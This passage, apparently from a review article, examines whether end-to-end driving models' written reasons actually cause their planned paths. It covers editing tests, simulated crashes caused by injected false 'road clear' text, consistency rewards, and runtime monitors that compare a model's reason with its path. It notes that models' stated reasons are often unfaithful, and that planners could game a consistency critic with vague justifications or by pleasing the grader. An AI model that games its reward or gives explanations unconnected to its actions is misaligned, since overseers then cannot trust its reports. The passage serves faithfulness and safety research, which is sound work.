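The same researchers checked whether the models' unedited text matched their paths. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give.

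These rates may understate how well the Alpamayo models follow their text, because bends in the road can hide small movements. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended and describe no correction for curvature. A road with a radius of 500 metres curves 2.5 metres sideways over 50 metres (50²/(2 × 500)). If a car nudges half a metre left on a right-hand bend, as its text says, it still finishes 2 metres to the right, and the test would count the text as wrong.

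They also report that the median end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 metres apart. If bends were equally common in both groups, their effects should roughly cancel out, and half-metre nudges would separate the medians by about a metre. But if bends spread the end points with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the standard error of the difference between the medians would also be about a metre with 155 cases, so the nudges could easily go unnoticed. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane would largely solve this problem.

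AutoVLA's high rate isn't strong evidence of faithfulness either. Its median "left" and "right" paths ended 7 metres apart on DriveLM, which suggests turns at junctions more than small shifts within a lane. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and the left turn. The editing test fits this explanation, since changing the decision in AutoVLA's text changed its path only modestly.

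### When text matters but its meaning doesn't

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) also found that agreement between text and driving can be misleading. They ran ORION and both Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator and compared each model's text about speed with what its planner did. ORION's text and planner agreed in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% as the model approached a stopped car. Much of this disagreement arose because the model slowed early and then crept forward at a steady speed while its text still called for slowing.

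In 60 to 72% of the cases where a pedestrian stood or walked in the car's lane more than 10 metres ahead, ORION's text mentioned things that weren't there. In a manual check of 126 of its three-part texts, about 14% contradicted themselves.

The researchers then replaced ORION's text while it drove on an empty road. When the new text said that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and the car should stop, ORION sped up from an average of 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. It braked at an average of one step per drive, but with its own text it would have braked at about 43.

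ORION slowed down in response to a text it had once written before braking, even though the text described a clear road and recommended maintaining speed. The text shortened ORION's planned path by 0.43 metres over three seconds, and the same words in shuffled order shortened it by 0.42 metres. Replacing every word with "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's descriptions of this road, shortened the path by 0.82 metres. When each answer consisted of "depicts" repeated 150 times, the path was 3.7 metres shorter.

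Nguyen and colleagues call ORION's reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the driving without causing it. More precisely, the text affects the path, but its meaning doesn't seem to matter. The text and path probably agree because both respond to the same images.

### When false text causes a crash

Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of its text. On the same empty road, text telling it to stop for a car shortened its planned path over two seconds by 0.39 metres, and text telling it to stop for a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres. Text telling it to accelerate lengthened the path by 0.08 metres. As a check, Nguyen and colleagues reinserted the model's own sentence using the same procedure, and the planned path didn't change.

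Those figures come from open-loop tests. In a closed loop, with the same false text inserted at every step, the effect built up. After 5.9 seconds, the car given text about an obstructing car had travelled 20 metres less than usual, about a third of the route. Text telling the car to accelerate made no clear difference to the distance.

On another empty road, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four trials while writing about obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, the model finished the route every time. This is good evidence that its false reasons had caused it to get stuck.

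The researchers then placed a real obstacle on the road and kept telling the model that the road was clear. With its own text, Alpamayo-1.5 had stopped for the obstacle every time. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

If what the model writes affects how it drives, a false statement can cause a crash. Faithful text can therefore create a safety risk that ordinary driving scores don't measure. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. However, the crashes came from text that the researchers had forced into the model, so they don't show how often the model would make such an error itself.

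These effects would probably differ in size on real roads. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on real camera images, so CARLA's graphics were unfamiliar and may have made it rely more on text. The tests of ORION don't have this problem, because its training data came from CARLA.

The same braking texts shortened Alpamayo-R1's path by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to Alpamayo-1.5's additional reinforcement learning, which rewarded agreement between text and action. But they also report that Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

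### Why the tests disagree about Alpamayo-1.5

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5 in one nuScenes scene, where the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives that called for caution, an emergency stop, hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. All five produced nearly the same path. Removing the reasoning also left the path almost unchanged, as long as the model could still use the images and the car's recent motion.

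Wagner and colleagues also found that the planned path depended little on the stated reasoning. They tested Alpamayo-1.5 on 400 nine-second recordings of unusual situations, such as road closures, accidents and construction zones. Their planning score runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for a path like an expert driver's. When they hid the reasoning from the model's path decoder, the average score rose from 4.69 to 4.81, a change close to the variation between runs. When they made the model choose words more and more randomly until the reasoning was nonsense, agreement between the text and the path fell much more than the planning score did.

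The table compares these results with the other tests of Alpamayo-1.5.

| Source | Change to the text | Driving data | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | Decision contradicted | 349 real events | Displacement from the original path | 14 to 19% of the blanking effect |
| Manalu and colleagues | Text deleted | 349 real events | Displacement from the original path | 0.2% of the blanking effect |
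| Nguyen and colleagues | False order to stop at every step | Empty simulated road | Distance driven in a closed loop | 15 to 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds |
| Chembu and colleagues | Five contradictory reasons | One real scene | Spread of the planned paths | None visible |
| Wagner and colleagues | Text hidden or garbled | 400 unusual real situations | Planning score | Slight or moderate |

Much of the conflict between these results disappears when we separate tests that remove the reasoning text from tests that contradict it. Every test that removed Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning found little change while the model still had camera input. Garbling the text is closer to removing it than to contradicting it, because nonsense gives the model no other decision to follow. Contradicting the text had an effect in two of the three studies that tried it.

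The measures also differ. A planning score can stay the same when the path moves, because different paths can be equally good or equally bad. In Wagner and colleagues' scoring, a path that matches none of the reference paths usually gets a default of 3.5, minus any penalty for discomfort. Such a path could move several metres without changing its score, as long as it still matched no reference path. Alpamayo-1.5's median score was exactly 3.5. The difference in measures also explains how deleting AutoVLA's text could move its path by around half a metre in one study and slightly raise its planning score in another.

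The large effect in CARLA partly reflects the closed loop and the repeated text. After two seconds, the order to stop for a car had shortened Alpamayo-1.5's drive by about 2.1 metres, compared with 0.39 metres of planned distance in the open-loop test. The effect can't build up this way from a single edit to a recorded drive.

Chembu and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile because they did contradict the text. One scene can't establish that text never matters, and even in CARLA the text had no effect when a car was blocking the lane. But the model's paths stayed close together even when they hid both the images and the car's motion, which left the text as the only informative input. The decoder may ignore text in that condition, or the replacement text may never have reached it. Confirming that the decoder's stored values changed with the text would help rule out the second explanation.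 Until someone repeats the test on many scenes, the evidence from 349 real events should count for more.

Together, the tests suggest that Alpamayo-1.5's text has a limited influence on its driving, and that this influence grows when the scene is less clear. On most ordinary drives, the model's own text seems to add little to what it already gets from the cameras.

### Why good driving doesn't show that explanations are free

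If a driving model drives equally well whether or not it is trained with written reasons, the reasons may be faithful without hurting performance, or its driving may not depend on them. The same ambiguity affected Kim and Canny's steering network, where removing attention hardly changed the accuracy. To claim that faithful explanations don't hurt performance, a developer also has to show that changing the reasons changes the driving to match.

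Alpamayo 2, a newer Nvidia model, had the best planning score of any model that Wagner and colleagues tested. It scored 5.06, while the best of three older models without written reasoning scored 3.52. But Alpamayo 2 scored 5.10 with its reasoning hidden, so its advantage doesn't come from using that reasoning while driving. Training on written reasons may still have improved the network, and so may more data or a larger model.

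Alpamayo 2's stated and planned actions fully agreed in only 14% of situations. That figure overstates the disagreement, because full agreement requires four matches, one for steering and one for speed in each of two stretches of time. Individual stated and planned actions matched 56% of the time. If those matches were independent, all four would agree in only about 10% of situations. Across the ten models, full agreement ranged from 3% to 50%. It remained low when general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

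Models that answer questions about a scene well don't necessarily drive well either. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what affects the car, such as whether it would have continued if the light had been red. They found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy on these questions and the error in its planned paths. UniDrive-VLA had the lowest average path error, 0.68 metres, but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while guessing would get about 46%. The model that did best on the questions answered 71% correctly and had an average path error of 1.79 metres.

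They also gave the models 1,000 prompts with a changed premise and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed essentially the same in 34% and changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8%. These failures are weaker evidence about faithfulness than results from editing the models' own reasoning, because the premise came from the prompt and the cameras still showed the original scene. If a model ignores "suppose the light is red" when its cameras show a green light, it may be relying on the camera input over the prompt.

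### Letting the stated actions drive the car

Wagner and colleagues also tested a hybrid method that makes the text determine the path. It extracts the steering and speed commands from the reasoning and discards the model's own trajectory. A kinematic model, a few equations for how a car moves, then turns the commands into a path. The researchers tuned the strength of each command on recorded driving, with separate settings above and below 60 kilometres per hour. Changing a stated command changes the path directly, because the images can influence the path only through the text.

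This improved the average planning score for eight of the ten models. AutoVLA's rose from 3.13 to 3.90 and OneVL's from 3.91 to 4.42. When the hybrid path and AutoVLA's own path scored differently, the hybrid scored higher 86% of the time. The researchers conclude that most of these models reason well about what to do but fail to turn their decisions into good paths.

The gain depended heavily on how bad the original paths were. AutoVLA's were off by 22 metres on average, which left plenty of room for improvement. The six models not built specifically for driving had no path decoder, so they had to write their paths in their answers. Two of them often copied the car's past movement. Following their stated commands worked better than copying, but that doesn't mean the commands were good.

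Following the text made the two best planners drive worse. Alpamayo-1.5's score fell from 4.69 to 4.30 and Alpamayo 2's from 5.06 to 4.69, losses of about 8% and 7%. This comparison measures the performance lost to interpretability unusually directly, because each model used the same training and reasoning in both versions. Poor decisions and the limits of simple commands both contribute to the loss. Expert drivers' own actions scored only 5.93 out of 10 when reduced to commands and run through the kinematic model. A decoder that took its decision from the text but the shape of the road from the images might lose less.

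The hybrid method also makes only the commands faithful, because the kinematic model never receives the reasons for them. "Steer left because the lane is closed" and "steer left because of a cyclist" would produce the same path.

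## What does it cost to make a driving model follow its stated reasons?

Developers can reward a driving model in training when its path agrees with its reasons, or build it to plan from a stated decision. In the best-controlled test of such a reward, planned paths became 3 to 4% less accurate. The papers that report better driving compare their models with baselines that had less training or fewer labels. Making the path depend only on the stated decision ensures that the decision causes the path, but it lowered the scores of the two best planners in Wagner and colleagues' tests by 7 to 8%.

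### Do better paths come with better reasons?

Foutter and colleagues first checked whether training that improves a model's paths also improves its reasons. They compared Nvidia's Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether each reason fitted the image. The researchers separately recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

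The later version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its reason was also better. But its paths often improved when both reasons were equally poor, and sometimes when the annotator preferred the earlier version's reason. This suggests that paths can improve without help from the text. The evidence is rough because 200 scenes split into six categories leave about 33 in each, which gives each win rate a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points.

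### Training a critic

The researchers trained a second model, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistent reasoning so that they could reward consistency directly. It runs the five checks described earlier, which compare their planner's scene description, justification, decision and path with one another and with the camera image.

The 40,000 training examples were split equally among annotated human drives, the planner's own outputs, examples with one part swapped in from another scene, and examples that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had altered to be inconsistent. Gemini then labelled them all. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio is much smaller than Gemini, and its balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent examples equally, was 78 to 94%.

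The labelling instructions had two weaknesses. They had Gemini check the justification against the camera image and ignore the written description, so a justification could pass without following from the earlier text. They also required Gemini to accept a vague justification as consistent with any path. A planner could therefore raise its score by writing vaguer justifications, and the researchers don't report whether this happened.

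The planner's reward for each answer was

reward = −ADE + Σ ln p_k + format.

ADE is the average displacement error, in metres, between the planned path and the human's, p_k is the probability Pinocchio assigns to check k passing, and the format term is 1 for a properly laid out answer and −10 otherwise. If p_k falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward drops by ln 9, or about 2.2, the same as if ADE had risen by 2.2 metres. The weights on these terms set the trade-off between accuracy and consistency, so different weights could have produced a larger or smaller loss of accuracy.

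### The price of consistency

The planner generated 16 answers for each training scene, and training made the ones that scored above average more likely. The researchers trained four other planners from the same starting point, each with a different reward. One reward depended only on path accuracy. Another used an off-the-shelf model to score how well the reasoning matched a reference explanation. A third was higher when the reasoning made the planner more confident in its own path. The last was higher when swapping in reasoning for a different manoeuvre made the planner less confident in its path.

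The planners were trained on American scenes. The table shows their results on about 20,000 new scenes from Germany and 15,000 from the United States. A trace is fully consistent if Gemini judges that it passes all five checks.

| Reward | ADE, Germany (m) | Fully consistent, Germany (%) | ADE, US (m) | Fully consistent, US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.117 | 27.7 | 5.475 | 31.8 |
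| Path accuracy only | 4.169 | 43.4 | 3.745 | 47.4 |
| Match with reference reasoning | 4.282 | 57.5 | 3.800 | 62.4 |
| Confidence from own reasoning | 5.546 | 25.0 | 5.316 | 24.7 |
| Swapped reasoning | 4.196 | 43.9 | 3.734 | 48.9 |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4 | 3.858 | 64.8 |

Adding Pinocchio raised the error by 3.7% in Germany and 3.0% in the US, compared with rewarding path accuracy alone. Foutter and colleagues report a performance loss of about 5% in their text, more than their tables imply. Full consistency rose by about 18 percentage points in both countries.

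The comparison is well matched because both planners had the same starting point, data and training settings. Repeated trials varied by only about 0.01 metres, so the loss is larger than the noise in the evaluation, although the researchers don't describe repeating the training. Both planners write reasons, so the comparison measures the performance lost by making those reasons consistent, but not any lost by writing them.

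Accuracy and consistency often improved together. In Germany, rewarding path accuracy alone raised full consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%. Rewarding a match with reference reasoning raised it to 57.5% and increased the error by only 2.7%, achieving most of Pinocchio's benefit with less added error. However, that method needs a reference explanation for every training scene, while Pinocchio can evaluate a trace without one.

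The consistency gains are less certain than the accuracy losses. Gemini supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and also graded the finished planners, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini tends to rate highly. Some of the gain also came from better scene descriptions. In Germany, the two checks that involve the path improved less than the overall score. The decision check rose from 73.6% to 82.5%, and the justification check rose from 59.1% to 71.1%.

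Even perfect consistency would not prove that the text caused the path. The swapped-reasoning reward comes closest to rewarding causation, because it depends on what happens when the reasoning changes. It barely affected accuracy or consistency, raising the error by 0.6% in Germany and lowering it by 0.3% in the US. But a consistency score doesn't measure whether the planner relied more on its text. One could test this by editing the text of each finished planner and measuring the change in its path, as Manalu and colleagues did with other models.

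### Responding to unexpected hazards

Foutter and colleagues expected consistent reasoning to help most in rare situations. For 66 scenes with an artificially inserted hazard, they used Gemini to compare the model's answer with its answer to the original scene and judge whether the reason and the path each responded properly to the hazard. Gemini also judged whether the reason and the path matched both each other and the hazard.

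| Model | Reason responded (%) | Path responded (%) | Both matched the hazard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Path accuracy only | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Match with reference reasoning | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

The 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5 reported in the last column is based on rates of 7.6% and 4.6%, which are only five scenes and three. The 95% intervals are about 3 to 17% and 2 to 13%, so chance could easily explain the difference.

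The Pinocchio planner's path was a proper response to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its stated reason also matched the hazard in only five of them. In most of the other 16, the planner presumably reacted to something that its stated reason omitted or misdescribed. Training for consistency therefore left much of the planner's behaviour in these scenes unexplained.

The experiments tested the planners open-loop, meaning that none of them drove. Such tests can't show whether the 3 to 4% loss in accuracy would cause more collisions, or whether more consistent reasoning would prevent any.

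### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to agree with itself

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an earlier reward for consistency that came with more accurate paths. Nvidia's researchers trained the model on reasons for 700,000 video segments. Each label names at most one decision about speed and one about steering, chosen from a closed list that includes "yield" and "lane change". It also gives the causes of the decision. When a driver reacts to an event, the labelled moment is about half a second before the reaction, and the label may cite only causes from the preceding two seconds. This keeps events the driver had not yet seen out of the explanation.

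AI models such as GPT-5 produced most of the labels, and humans checked about a tenth of the data, which the researchers consider essential. Even a correct label only explains why a human driver acted, so it can't show that Alpamayo-R1 plans the same path for the same reason.

After this training, the researchers used reinforcement learning with three rewards:

- A large reasoning model scores the written reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference.
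- Software converts the path into simple motions, such as "steer left" or "strong decelerate", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.
- A safety reward favours paths that are smooth, close to the human's and free of collisions.

The table gives results for a small version of the model, with half a billion weights. A close encounter is a near miss or collision with another road user.

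| Training | ADE (m) | Reasoning score (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasons raised the grader's scores for them but made them less consistent with the paths, which also became slightly less accurate. Adding the consistency reward reduced the paths' error to 9.4% below its starting value. This may be because the reasoning reward moves the text closer to the human's decision, and the consistency reward then moves the path closer to the text.

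This result is compatible with the loss that Foutter and colleagues measured, because the two comparisons use different baselines. The Pinocchio planner also improved on its starting point, by 29% in Germany. The loss appeared only in comparison with a planner that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning for path accuracy alone, and the Alpamayo-R1 comparison includes no such model.

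The same problem affects the results in *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to drive through roadworks. Training on written reasons reduced the model's path error by 9.0%, and reinforcement learning reduced it by a further 3.0%. The second reduction is encouraging because the model was rewarded only for agreement between its stated steering and its path, not for accuracy. But the reward uses just five steering labels, so it can't measure whether the car slowed down as stated or whether the cones mentioned in the explanation affected the path.

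### What Alpamayo-R1 gained from written reasons

Nvidia's researchers also compared models fine-tuned with and without written reasons. They asked each model for six paths and measured the error of the best one. On difficult scenes, the model that output only paths had an error of 0.994 metres, and the model that wrote reasons first had an error of 0.868 metres, nearly 13% lower. A model that first listed simple motions, without causes, had an error of 0.928 metres, so about half of the improvement came from stating the action rather than the reason for it. On more ordinary scenes, written reasons reduced the error by 4.8% when the model also received a route.

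In 75 difficult closed-loop simulations, the model with reasons left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for the path-only baseline. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty of 2 to 3 points. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When the researchers counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the two models were almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres.

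The baseline had the same driving recordings but not the reason labels. A fairer baseline would also learn from those labels, but plan without writing anything. That baseline might keep much of the benefit, since Alpamayo-R1's path depended only modestly on what it wrote in the text-editing studies.

Writing the reasons also takes time. On the same hardware, the path-only model took 29 milliseconds per plan and Alpamayo-R1 took 99, including 70 to generate 40 tokens of text. The researchers consider up to 100 milliseconds acceptable for real-time driving.

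### Planning from a fixed list of decisions

A shorter statement reduces this delay and gives the path decoder something more definite to follow. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, replaces sentences with two to six labels from a fixed vocabulary. For a right turn near a pedestrian, the model could output RIGHT_TURN_PREPARE, DECELERATE and HAZARD_YIELD. A decoder then generates a path for the next six seconds.

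The model learned from about 3.6 million examples. For most of them, software identified the manoeuvre in a recorded drive, and several vision-language models generated possible reasons for it. Each label combined the manoeuvre with the reason that had the most agreement.

During training, the path decoder received these correct labels instead of the model's own predictions. The labels contain information about what the driver was going to do, which is often unclear from the images. For example, if a car could reasonably stay in its lane or move left, only the label shows which path the decoder should produce. Training therefore strongly pushes the decoder to use the labels.

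But the decoder can still draw on the images, so the path doesn't have to depend on the labels. XPeng's team calls the labels "executable" but doesn't report an experiment that changes a label and measures how the path changes. Replacing a lane-change label with LANE_KEEPING in the same scene would be a simple test.

The team compared the design with three alternatives. One wrote no reasons, one wrote long explanations, and one used compact labels that did not pair reasons with actions. The table gives average errors in metres over six seconds, measured across the road and along it.

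| Version | All driving, across | All driving, along | Lane changes, across | Lane changes, along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.261 | 1.645 | 0.594 | 1.822 |
| Long explanation | 0.280 | 1.438 | 0.359 | 1.622 |
| Compact labels without paired reasons | 0.251 | 1.374 | 0.335 | 1.545 |
| XCoT-VLA | 0.216 | 1.323 | 0.309 | 1.455 |

XCoT-VLA's errors were 17 to 48% lower than the path-only model's. The simpler labels produced most of the reduction in error along the road, so pairing each action with its reason contributed little to that reduction.

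Other experiments in *XCoT-VLA* found smaller gains and some losses. In one lane-change test, adding the labels reduced the error across the road by 18% but slightly increased the error along it. Extra navigation data brought the reduction to 24%. The team warns against comparing these figures with the main lane-change results, although the path-only model's errors are identical in both sets of results.

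In another test, where the model processed the labels and the path in partly separate components, the labels reduced the error across the road by 19% but increased the error along it by 2.6%. When the labels and the path shared those components, the error along the road in the first two seconds more than quadrupled. The benefit of stating decisions therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model. None of these tests was closed-loop.

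The speed improvement is much clearer. XPeng's team estimates that generating six labels takes 39 to 66 milliseconds, depending on the length of the input, while an 80-token explanation takes 279 to 307. A car that plans 12 times a second has 83 milliseconds for each plan.

The team also proposes further training that freezes the path decoder and changes only the part that predicts the labels. That part also processes the image information that the decoder uses, so training could improve the path without changing the labels. A better path would therefore not necessarily come from better labels. The team has not yet published results for this method.

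### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

A short list of decisions can't specify everything that matters about a path. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the model outputs DECELERATE. Over the next three seconds, the car travels 40.5 metres if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, but 27 metres if it brakes at 4. Both paths fit the label, but the 13.5-metre difference could determine whether the car hits a pedestrian.

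The labels also omit timing. XCoT-VLA puts the main manoeuvre first and the other labels after it in a fixed order, so the sequence doesn't show whether the car should slow down before or during a lane change. HAZARD_YIELD also doesn't identify the hazard. If a cyclist and a pedestrian are both near the road, a passenger can't tell from the label which one the car is yielding to.

Developers could add labels for braking strength, timing and particular road users, but the list would soon become long and still omit situations nobody had anticipated. Alpamayo-R1's training data uses a closed list for decisions and free text for causes. This is more expressive, but the consistency reward checks only the behaviour, so a model can earn it while stating the wrong cause for the right manoeuvre.

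Letting the decoder see the images supplies the missing detail, but it also lets the decoder work out a different decision from them.

### Checking the reason before the car acts

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and compare its reason with its path before the car moves. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested this on 150 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged a third of the reasons unreliable, usually because the images didn't support what the model claimed to see. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path.

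Seven of those 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched their reasons, so a mismatch is a useful warning. Mismatches are hard to detect automatically because a path that follows a bend can look like a lane change. Giving a language model the path's position relative to the lane, as well as its coordinates, raised the F1 score from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the language model.

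False alarms were still common, even though people had already removed the unreliable reasons by hand. A monitor in a real car would have to remove such reasons itself, quickly enough to intervene, and the car would need a safe alternative when the monitor raised an alarm.

A check can also give the text a causal role if it determines what the system does next. Yu and colleagues describe a method for robots handling objects on a table, which samples several actions, simulates their outcomes and picks one that matches the written plan. Changing the plan can change the action, even if the plan didn't influence which actions were sampled. The method takes extra computing, and the robot can follow its plan only if at least one sampled action fits it.
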